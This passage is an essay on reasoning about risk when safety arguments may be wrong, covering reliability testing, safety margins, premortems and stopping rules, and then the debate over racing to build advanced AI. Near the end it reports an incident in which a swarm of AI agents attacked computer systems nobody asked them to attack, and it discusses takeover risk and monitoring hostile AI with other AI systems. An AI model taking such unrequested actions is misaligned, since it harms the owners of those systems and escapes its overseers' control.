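If t equals t₀, the result is 1/2, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester needs to have seen a billion already. A tester who has good reasons to expect a low failure rate needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

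Littlewood and Strigini find a similar problem with relying on a good design method. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). The council would need to know of 9,998 similar dams that had all stood for a lifetime to estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000 this way.

Engineers often build very reliable machines from less reliable parts by adding spares. One could similarly have three teams each write a version of the same program and let the computers vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on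 a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the failures were independent. Nobody can confirm independence by testing at the levels of reliability aviation requires. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested for 100 years would probably never see one.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers now had to worry whether the simulator and the program checking the answers were right. The requirements had also become harder to meet. Sizewell B's protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the target for a newer British reactor design was one in a billion.

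Aviation regulators deal with this by accepting evidence of careful design and checking in place of test statistics. This approach has worked well on the whole, partly because investigators can learn from every crash. But Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a reminder that such assessments can be badly wrong.

### How doubt adds to the claimed risk

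Since nobody can be certain that a plan meets a limit, the doubt has to count as part of the risk. Let p be the highest probability of failure that engineers claim and x the probability that their claim is false. In the worst case, the probability is exactly p if the claim is true, and failure is certain if it is false. The overall risk is then:

(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

This is the earlier formula for the overall risk, with the risk if the argument fails set to 1.

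Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, use this bound to examine a practice they had seen in real safety cases. Engineers who need a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 argue that it is below 1 in 10,000, and expect the extra factor of ten to cover any doubt. For this to work in the worst case, x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x must be no more than 0.001. That limits x to 0.0009 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.09%, so the engineers must be about 99.91% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. If they are only 99% confident, the overall risk could be about 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit.

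Even if the engineers claim the system is perfect, their doubt about that claim must be below 0.1%. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, they need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three thought it very unreliable. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but averaging over the whole range of their beliefs gave a failure probability of about 1 in 100.

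Assuming certain failure is extreme, because a dam with a flawed safety argument may still stand. Bishop and colleagues instead use the highest probability of failure that an assessor finds believable. If engineers are 99% confident that the probability of failure is 1 in a billion, and it could be at most 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong, the overall risk could be as high as about 1 in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the claimed figure. Accident-free use lowers this upper limit slowly. Someone who is 80% confident in a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident before the limit falls to 1 in 10,000.

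Design C met the council's limit when the council assumed that a dam with an unsound safety argument has a 1 in 5 chance of collapsing. If the council instead assumes that such a dam is certain to collapse, C's risk is 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about 1 in 9,900, which just misses the limit. The risk is the same if the council keeps the 1 in 5 chance but uses the highest credible chance that the argument is unsound, 0.0005. So besides setting a limit of 1 in 10,000, the council has to decide how cautious the risk estimate must be. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar proposal for British regulation, which would require engineers to be *as confident as reasonably practicable* as well as to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

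### When no option meets the limit

Yudkowsky's rule was not to proceed until he knew that the ground was safe. Lara Foster, a reader of his essay, asked how he could ever be sure, and how he would know that the experts checking his work weren't just agreeing with him. Taken literally, his rule sets the limit on risk at zero, which no dam can meet. It would also rule out leaving the valley alone if a flood could destroy the town.

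The rule makes more sense if it requires a low limit on risk, a stated level of confidence, and evidence that outsiders can check. Those requirements would have been enough to stop Yudkowsky in 1997, because his argument for building the machine included no estimate of the risk.

Even a limit above zero can exclude every option. Suppose the valley is unsuitable for C, and if the council builds nothing, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood will destroy the town within 50 years. A's risk is 1 in 500 and B's is 1 in 5,000, so all three remaining options exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000.

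The council could say that its limit applies only to dangers it creates, so building nothing would pass. This distinction matters to some extent when a project endangers people who would have been safe without it, as at RHIC. Here it would leave the residents with five times the risk they would face under B, and it probably matters little to them whether a deadly flood comes from a river or a reservoir.

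Critics told Kent that his limits were "impossibly Utopian" and would stop progress. He replied that nobody had shown this with specific cases. He added that regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely, and that the RHIC physicists could probably have lowered their bound a great deal with more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments. If a limit proved impossible to apply consistently, he would reconsider it. His answer is good for a collider, which can be delayed, but weaker for a town, because it might flood during the delay.

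The council can at least work out how long it can wait without exceeding its limit of 1 in 10,000. A flood risk of 1 in 1,000 over 50 years is about 1 in 50,000 per year, so the council could look for something better for nearly five years before the risk from waiting reached that limit.

If it still finds nothing, the engineers will be tempted to revise their estimates until B passes. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini recommend admitting the problem instead. When nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, people can reject it, use it while admitting that their confidence is limited, or openly set a looser requirement, at least at first. Setting a looser requirement is a political decision about what risk is acceptable, and engineers shouldn't present it as a technical finding.

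With these figures, the council should choose B, which gives the town the best chance of surviving, and record it as an exception to the limit. Raising the limit to 1 in 5,000 would also permit B, but it would allow the next dam to be equally dangerous, even if a safer design were available by then.

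## Reducing the risk before committing, and deciding when to stop

Before the council settles for an exception to its limit, it can try to make the dam safer or learn more about it. Design A looked bad because its safety argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and an unsound argument meant a 1 in 5 chance of collapse. The council can try to lower both probabilities.

### Independent arguments

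If a safety argument might be wrong, engineers can look for a second argument that would still hold if the first failed. Giddings and Mangano (2008) made such an argument about black holes at the LHC in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*.

They begin with the usual argument that any such black hole would evaporate in about 10^−27 seconds. Stephen Hawking's original derivation of this effect used assumptions that apparently don't hold, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. More generally, in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would prevent these black holes from decaying.

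If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years, as with strangelets. Most would start with an electric charge, so matter would slow them down as they passed through it. The Earth would stop those up to about half the largest mass the LHC could create, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun are still here, so charged black holes must be harmless. The danger remains only if black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which this happens, because similar quantum principles lie behind both processes.

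Their third argument assumes that it happens anyway. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow. Its growth would depend on the distance below which gravity becomes stronger than normal, as it must in any theory that allows the LHC to make black holes. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do serious damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes from cosmic rays would have got stuck in white dwarfs, which are far denser than the Earth, and destroyed them, but astronomers see white dwarfs over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them.

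As Ord and colleagues point out, each argument covers part of the doubt that the previous one left. The chance that all three fail is:

P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails) × P(third fails | first two fail)

If each factor were 1 in 100, the product would be 1 in a million. But if all three arguments relied on one premise with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail would be at least 1 in 1,000. Further arguments from the same premise could not bring it below that.

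The second and third arguments about the LHC both depend on what cosmic rays consist of and how many arrive. Giddings and Mangano allow for this by assuming the worst about the rays' composition. The calculations for the Earth and for white dwarfs also share a model of how black holes absorb matter, but I think this matters less, because if black holes grow faster than the model predicts, the Earth is in more danger but the white dwarfs should have disappeared sooner. Slower growth would make the white dwarfs weaker evidence but give the Earth more time.

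A set of arguments can also leave out a possibility. Within about two months, the critic R. Plaga proposed a danger from metastable black holes, which are neither fully stable nor quick to decay. Giddings and Mangano had to answer him separately, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008).

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system was safe from misuse in cyberattacks. That part held only if every claim in it was true. Each extra claim in such an argument lowers confidence in the whole, as with the 30 steps of the strangelet argument. The paper suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might support it better than a single argument of this kind.

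The council could ask a second team to make its own argument for design A. Suppose that argument also has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound. If the two are independent, both are unsound only 1 time in 10,000, and A is worth about 98 million rather than −100 million. But if half of each team's chance of error comes from a geological survey they both use, both arguments are unsound about 1 time in 200, and A's value is slightly below zero. A second survey would therefore help the council more than a third team using the same survey.

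Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modeled two arguments that share doubts in this way. One relied on tests in which a program never failed, and the other on a mathematical proof that the program met its specification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. With other starting beliefs, a successful second argument *reduced* confidence in the program.

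The dam shows how this might happen. After a successful test on a scale model, the engineers are 95% sure that the survey is right. They are 99% sure the dam is safe if the survey is right and 50% sure if it is wrong, which makes them about 96.6% sure overall. They then run a strict analysis that uses the same survey. If the survey is right, half of all safe dams pass and no unsafe ones do. If the survey is wrong, it makes the rock look so strong that every dam passes. When their dam passes, their confidence that it is safe should fall from about 96.6% to 95.2%, because a pass is about twice as likely with a bad survey as with a good one. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts have this problem.

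### Safety margins

Engineers can also design the dam so that a mistake does less harm. If they expect a beam to carry 50 tons, they might make it strong enough for 100, which gives it a *safety factor* of 2.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things that safety factors guard against: heavier loads or weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often estimate probabilities for the first two, though seldom for extreme cases. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in how people use it. Engineers can't fully account for a calculation's errors within the calculation itself, but extra strength can help even against a mistake nobody has thought of.

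People who optimize using only the stated risk tend to remove these margins. Suppose the engineers could widen the base of design A for 10 million, which would reduce the chance of collapse if the safety argument is unsound from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50. At the stated risk of one in a million, the expected loss from a collapse is only 0.1 million, so the wider base seems wasteful. But once the council includes the 1 in 100 chance that the argument is unsound, the wider base raises A's value from −100 million to about 70 million.

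Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and the money could save far more people elsewhere. He argues that a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and not having them would then be disastrous.

An economist could reasonably reply that the analyst's mistake was trusting the risk estimate, not comparing costs with benefits. If allowing for error made the risk of sinking a thousand times higher, as it did for the one-in-a-billion report, the lifeboats would cost about $1 million per life saved, which many governments would pay. But that calculation requires an estimate of the chance of error, and a safety margin can protect people even when nobody has a good estimate. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design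 replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers should use both methods. Probabilities are particularly useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures.

A margin helps only with some kinds of failure. A wider base does little good if water dissolves all the rock beneath it, so engineers also put different barriers one behind another. Sweden's plan for nuclear waste encloses it in a copper canister, then clay, then deep rock, although an ordinary risk calculation would not require all three.

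People can also use up a safety margin by taking more risk. Drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. The *Titanic* could stay afloat with four of its sixteen compartments flooded, and its owners provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. The council would make the same mistake if it widened the base and then dropped the evacuation plan.

The right size for a safety margin is also unclear. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes rules in which the safety factor depends partly on uncertainty about the model and partly on whether people will be in or near the structure. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* mentions advice to multiply the calculated amount of concrete for a dam by 3 or even 8 to protect against overconfidence, but reports finding no published test of how well this works.

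### Tests and commitment in stages

The council could fill the reservoir a quarter at a time and check the dam at each level. If the dam leaks when the reservoir is a quarter full, engineers have time to lower the water, and less water would flood the town if they failed.

This helps only if the flaw appears early. The total force of water on a dam rises with the square of the water's depth, so filling a reservoir to half its full depth tests the dam at only a quarter of the full load. If the soluble rock is high on the valley side, the water won't touch it until the reservoir is nearly full. Similarly, tests on shorter lists couldn't reveal the flaw in the search routine that failed only on very long ones.

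The engineers can learn more from the early stages by comparing what happens with what their model predicted. Ord and colleagues recommend this when a model of a rare disaster also predicts smaller, more common accidents. If the model predicts 10 liters of seepage a minute with the reservoir a quarter full and the engineers measure 100, they have reason to doubt the model's prediction for a full reservoir, even though the dam has held.

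British nuclear regulators are similarly strict about software. Littlewood and Wright report that they consider any failure during testing unacceptable, whatever the estimated failure rate. This seems sensible to me when the safety case depends on understanding the system, because an unexpected failure is evidence that the engineers do not understand it.

Tests also have to resemble real use. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider a system that should fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 demands without failing (0.999^4,603). A tester who sees 4,603 successes can therefore be 99% confident that the system meets its target, provided the test demands match the real ones. If the tester is only 99%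 sure that they match, the doubt about the system could be as high as 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 2%. Millions more tests of the same kind could remove the 1% doubt that comes from limited testing, but not the 1% doubt about whether the tests match real use.

A staged plan also needs a way to stop between stages. Teton Dam, in Idaho, collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time, and 11 people died. Its main outlet was not finished, so the operators could not control how fast the water rose.

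### Waiting for information

Waiting is valuable if the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime and still act on it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible project can therefore be the wrong choice today even if it has a positive expected value and the decision-maker doesn't mind risk. For example, someone who waits a year before developing a wild valley can use what they learn that year to decide whether to go ahead, a chance they would lose by developing it now. The extra value of being able to decide later is called *option value*.

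Suppose the council can only build A or build nothing, and building nothing is worth 0. A's expected value is about −100 million, so the council should not build. Now suppose a study costing 5 million would reveal for certain whether A's safety argument is sound. There is a 99% chance that the argument is sound, and the council would then build a dam worth 99.9 million. Otherwise it would build nothing. With the study, the council's expected value rises from 0 to 0.99 × 99.9 + 0.01 × 0 − 5, or about 94 million.

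The study can be worth its price even when A already looks good, as these figures in millions show:

| Chance that A's argument is unsound | Build A now | Build nothing | Study first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −100 | 0 | 94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 0 | 95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 0 | 95 |

In the second row, a council that asked only whether A was better than nothing would build at once and give up about 15 million. In the third row, the study costs more than it is worth; it breaks even at about 1 in 4,000.

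No real study is certain to find every flaw. If this one misses 10% of unsound arguments, the choice in the first row is worth about 74 million rather than 94 million. If it misses more than about 47%, the council should save its money and not build. But after a favorable result, A would meet the council's limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the study misses fewer than about 5% of unsound arguments.

The study's value also depends on the alternatives. If the council can also build B, which is worth 70 million, the same perfect study raises the value of its choice only from 70 million to about 95 million. If the river may flood during the study, the council has to subtract the expected flood loss from the study's value.

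Waiting without learning anything has no option value. A council that puts off the decision for five years but drills no boreholes will face the same choice again, with five years of benefits lost. Waiting can also close options, for example if the only firm able to build B goes out of business.

### Red teams and premortems

Critics can sometimes find a flaw with fewer resources than a new study would need. Ord and colleagues recommend having a "blue" team try to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team try to show that the danger is real, with each team criticizing the other's work over several rounds. They think that this and independent replication could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely, but they cite no experiment that shows it.

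The council needs to know how many flaws its critics miss. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for people who have to approve AI systems. In one, the decision-maker writes down a prediction and a level of confidence before each red-team result arrives. In another, someone plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are. This second exercise would give the council a rough estimate. If its critics find only half of the planted errors, they may well miss half of the real ones, and a review that poor would not make A worth building. However, three errors are a very small sample, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

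A *premortem* is a simpler exercise. The leader announces that the project has failed badly, and each team member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method in 2007, describes a team that was developing software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run properly on the laptops used in the field.

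In experiments from 1989, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Klein cited these experiments when he wrote that imagining this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, corrects his claim.

Later experiments give the method some support. The review describes a 2010 study in which Elizabeth Veinott and her colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested the method with 53 students, using a plan to make everyone at a university change their email password. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence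 in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did about equally well.

But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. In the most relevant experiment, a 2016 study that the review also describes, David Gallop and his colleagues gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a real project's plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The participants worked in teams of four to six for 45 minutes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both original and plausible, and suggested better changes. The premortem teams were also more likely to spot serious risks that the original planners had missed.

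People don't always act on the problems they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams on year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports another difficulty, found in four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people who did them tended to blame their imagined failures on luck or the weather rather than on their own skill or effort. They also did no more than other participants to improve their results. Similarly, the council's engineers might write "an exceptional flood" when they should write "we misread the survey".

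Results from practice are more encouraging. In field exercises with 52 US Army cadets, teams that held a premortem made fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military method, and took no longer. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them very good at bringing out risks. However, it chose to review the method because people at the site already thought well of it.

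The council should hold a premortem, since it takes only an hour or two, and should ask for at least one possible cause of failure that would be the engineers' own fault. People may list a danger without changing the plan, so the council should also require a written answer to every serious cause raised.

### Deciding when to stop

A planner who finds a serious flaw has to decide whether to repair the plan or stop. In 2001, Yudkowsky stopped assuming that a superintelligence could not be dangerous, but he only added Friendly AI to his old strategy as a precaution. This made the doubt easier to face, because he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%, without giving up the project. But no single change was large enough to make him reconsider the whole strategy. After he dropped his idea of a huge open-source project, he went back over his old arguments against restricting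 technology instead of rethinking the plan.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he should have declared a "halt, melt and catch fire" event, a phrase adapted from an old computing joke about an instruction that makes a machine stop and burn. Under this rule, someone who discovers that a basic assumption is false should stop completely, set aside every belief that depended on it, and work out the plan again from the beginning.

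When evidence arrives in small pieces, the probability should usually move in small steps, but it is a mistake to let each repair cancel the doubt raised earlier. Suppose the council starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that A's argument is unsound, and each of three discoveries doubles it. The chance is now about 1 in 125. Not building becomes the better choice at about 1 in 200, so the council should stop. But if the engineers patch their report after each discovery and the council goes back to 1 in 1,000 every time, it will never stop, however many such discoveries there are.

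The council can write down its stopping conditions before work starts, while nobody has yet spent money or promised voters a dam. It might agree to stop if its risk estimate rises above 1 in 200, if a borehole finds a cavity, or if seepage is more than twice the predicted amount. Precise conditions are harder to explain away later, but they cover only the warnings somebody thought of. The council therefore also needs a general condition, such as stopping if the engineers can't explain a result within a month.

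Stopping too readily also has drawbacks. One reader of Yudkowsky's account suggested that people hold on to their strategies because this often works, since a new fact seldom overturns everything they believe. Yudkowsky grants that the instinct keeps people from wasting effort by constantly changing direction.

Suppose again that A's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, so that building A now is worth about 80 million. Before construction, the engineers drill boreholes. They find a cavity 90% of the time if the argument is unsound, but also 20% of the time if it is sound, because many cavities are harmless. If the council abandons A for good whenever they find one, the plan is worth about 78 million, which is less than if it ignored the boreholes. If it instead pauses and pays for the 5 million study, the plan is worth about 97 million, because a false alarm then costs the council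 5 million rather than the full value of the dam.

So the council can use sensitive warning signs, as long as they lead to a pause and a fresh look rather than automatic cancellation. It should also decide in advance who can end the pause. If the engineers who designed A make that decision, they may just repair their argument and carry on.

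## The argument in the dispute over building advanced AI

If the council pauses its dam, nobody else will build a worse one in the same valley. An AI developer that pauses can't count on its rivals to stop too. Yudkowsky first made his argument about AI projects, and the threat from rivals is still one of the main reasons people give for going ahead despite his argument.

Legg pressed the point under the 2008 essay. He understood Yudkowsky to want an extremely robust way of making AI safe before anyone built a powerful system. Legg thought finding one would take longer than building the first powerful system, so a project that waited for it would probably lose. It might also miss important problems by working on safety without a concrete design. Yudkowsky replied that engineers couldn't add safety as a separate part, because a safe AI is one whose makers have ruled out large classes of unstable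 designs. Legg answered that this didn't help, because a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and so was unlikely to finish first or to affect the future at all.

Nesov objected that nobody gains by finishing sooner unless they know their plan will turn out well. A team that intends to switch on its machine only once it knows the machine is safe can't get there faster by skipping the safety work. But he was willing to gamble on a plan with a known 1% chance of success when doom was otherwise almost certain. He and Legg therefore disagreed mainly about whether a hurried project has any real chance of success.

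Another reader, Yvain, argued that a careful project should study safety until going full speed gives a better expected result than more study, and that when this happens depends on how close its rivals are. Carl Shulman, the commenter who warned about biased use of the race argument, thought a project can be right to skip some precautions when the better chance of beating a more reckless rival outweighs the added danger of its own machine.

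### When a worse rival justifies going ahead

Suppose a developer thinks its own AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's would have a 40% chance. Roger Dearnaley used roughly these figures in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), to explain why Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had not simply stopped. Let r be the developer's risk, s the rival's risk, and q the probability that the rival builds its AI if the developer stops. Going ahead is then less dangerous than stopping if:

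r < q × s

If the rival is certain to build, going ahead cuts the risk from 40% to 20%. Stopping is safer if the rival is less than 50% likely to build.

This assumes the developer is sure to win. If it wins with probability w, and the competition makes the rival hurry and raises the rival's risk to s′, the left side becomes w × r + (1 − w) × s′.

| Case | Risk if the developer goes ahead | Risk if it stops | Safer choice |
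|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is certain to build | 20% | 40% | Going ahead |
| The rival has a 40% chance of building | 20% | 16% | Stopping |
| The rival is certain to build, but the developer's true risk is 45% | 45% | 40% | Stopping |
| The developer has an even chance of winning, and the race raises the rival's risk to 65% | 42.5% | 40% | Stopping |
| The developer stops to seek a joint pause and has an even chance of getting one | 20% | 15% | Stopping |

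In the last row, a joint pause gives everyone time to cut the risk to 5%. If the talks fail, the developer resumes work with a smaller lead, and the risk is 25%. Stopping to negotiate is therefore safer than continuing to build if the talks have more than a 1 in 4 chance of success. If the pause were irreversible because the developer could not catch up again, the risk after failed talks would be the rival's 40%, and the talks would need about a 4 in 7 chance of success.

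The developer's estimate of its own risk is especially open to bias. Developers who underestimate that risk are more likely to go ahead, as in the unilateralist's curse.

A mistake that both developers share raises the risk from both AIs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the safety methods they both rely on are fundamentally flawed, and that either AI would then have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer's risk rises to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90%, or 41%, and the rival's rises to 55%. Going ahead is still safer if the rival is certain to build, just as design A was still safer than B when both stood on bad rock. But if the rival is not certain to build, going ahead is now safer only when the chance that it will is above about 75%, rather than 50%. The shared flaw also makes a joint pause more valuable, if the developers would use the time to find it.

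### The argument turned on its author

Yudkowsky's critics have used similar reasoning against him. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend Yudkowsky's institute. He imagined that the institute had built a vastly intelligent AI, had an apparently airtight argument that its goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He thought the task was probably too hard for even the best team willing to try it, so the institute could be better than every rival and still fail.

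Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure", even after decades of practice. Karnofsky added that the programmers might correctly write down values that turned out to be catastrophic, or that nobody might notice a flaw in the AI's picture of the world until the AI had made large changes. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their mistakes.

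Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90%. Even if he was right, the figure alone would not show that the institute should stop. If a rival's machine were certain to kill everyone, and the rival were more than 90% likely to build it, the institute's 90% risk would be the smaller danger.

Karnofsky's better objection was that the institute had left out an option. An AI could work as a *tool*, which calculates the best action and displays it, rather than as an *agent*, which carries it out. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought a powerful tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent, and that the institute might be increasing the risk by concentrating on agents. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, agreed that it had not answered this point clearly in writing.

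Some people told Karnofsky that others would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was to stop people from launching such machines. Karnofsky was right that a less dangerous kind of AI was possible, but competing companies built agents anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

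Other critics have looked at Yudkowsky's forecasts. By 2022, he thought AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) replied with six examples of what he considered overconfidence, starting with the nanotechnology forecast of 1999. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making an AI that rewrote itself. He thought it plausible that the AI could then multiply the world's economic output by 10^20 in little more than a week. Progress in AI has instead taken enormous amounts of computing power and data.

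Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. People who make bold claims early in a new field also tend to have more visible failures than people who wait. Still, the record is a good reason to doubt that anyone should be nearly certain of disaster just because Yudkowsky is.

That doubt doesn't make AI safe. Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky's argument a 1 in 5 chance of being sound, and thinks disaster is certain if it is sound and 5% likely if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 5%, or 24%. This reader thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong but still estimates a higher risk than the developer in the table does.

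Yudkowsky has also moved away from the rule he stated in 2008, that he would not proceed until he knew the ground was safe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he was not asking for proof or certainty, and that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could carry out the task he had in mind. If everyone would otherwise die, as he believes, even a dangerous plan would be a great improvement.

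The task was to stop anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky argued that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, so the leader's caution would delay the danger by at most two years. A weak, safe system would not stop the others. His example of a powerful enough action was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used it to show roughly how much power was needed, and was not proposing it. By 2022 he accepted much of Legg's argument about rivals, but he thought no project was on course to build a machine both powerful enough and safe enough.

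### If every project would fail

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, propose a treaty to stop the race. Governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, r and s are both close to 100%, and a developer gains almost nothing by beating a worse rival.

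In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found its argument incomplete. They point out that engineers don't write an AI's behavior line by line but adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, so it may come to pursue goals the engineers never intended. They compare this to evolution, which favored humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up craving ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He also doubts that a hostile AI would necessarily win, since people could use other AI systems to watch it and tighten security at laboratories.

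Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, because engineers may discover a fault only when the probe is out of reach. They expect a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. If there is such a break, success with weaker systems is poor evidence about the first dangerous one. If abilities grow more gradually, developers can learn from each generation, much as the council learns by filling its reservoir in stages. Kraus finds no good reason to be sure of the break, but nobody has ruled it out, and he grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

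He also criticizes the book for assuming the world would hardly react. In its story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. In November 2026, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model to improve safety. This is evidence that developers react to danger, though not that they react enough.

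### The case for continuing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat the chance of disaster as fixed, and he expects the risks to be very small if developers make the right choices. If he is right, a careful developer can change r, and perhaps s, by taking part.

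He calls his way of changing s a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Rivals can also copy published safety research, and a company that builds leading models has more influence over the rest of the industry. If Anthropic left, this pressure would weaken and its rivals would remain.

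Developers also need capable models to study. In his September essay, Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too limited to show the problems that matter. He compares working on them to trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are so informative that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that had left the field in 2023 would not have these models to study.

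The benefits of advanced AI also matter. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths, or about 0.2% of the people now alive. A year's delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by at least 0.2 percentage points to prevent more deaths among them than it caused. A delay that didn't lower the risk would be a disaster, but one that lowered it from 20% to 15% would do far more good than harm.

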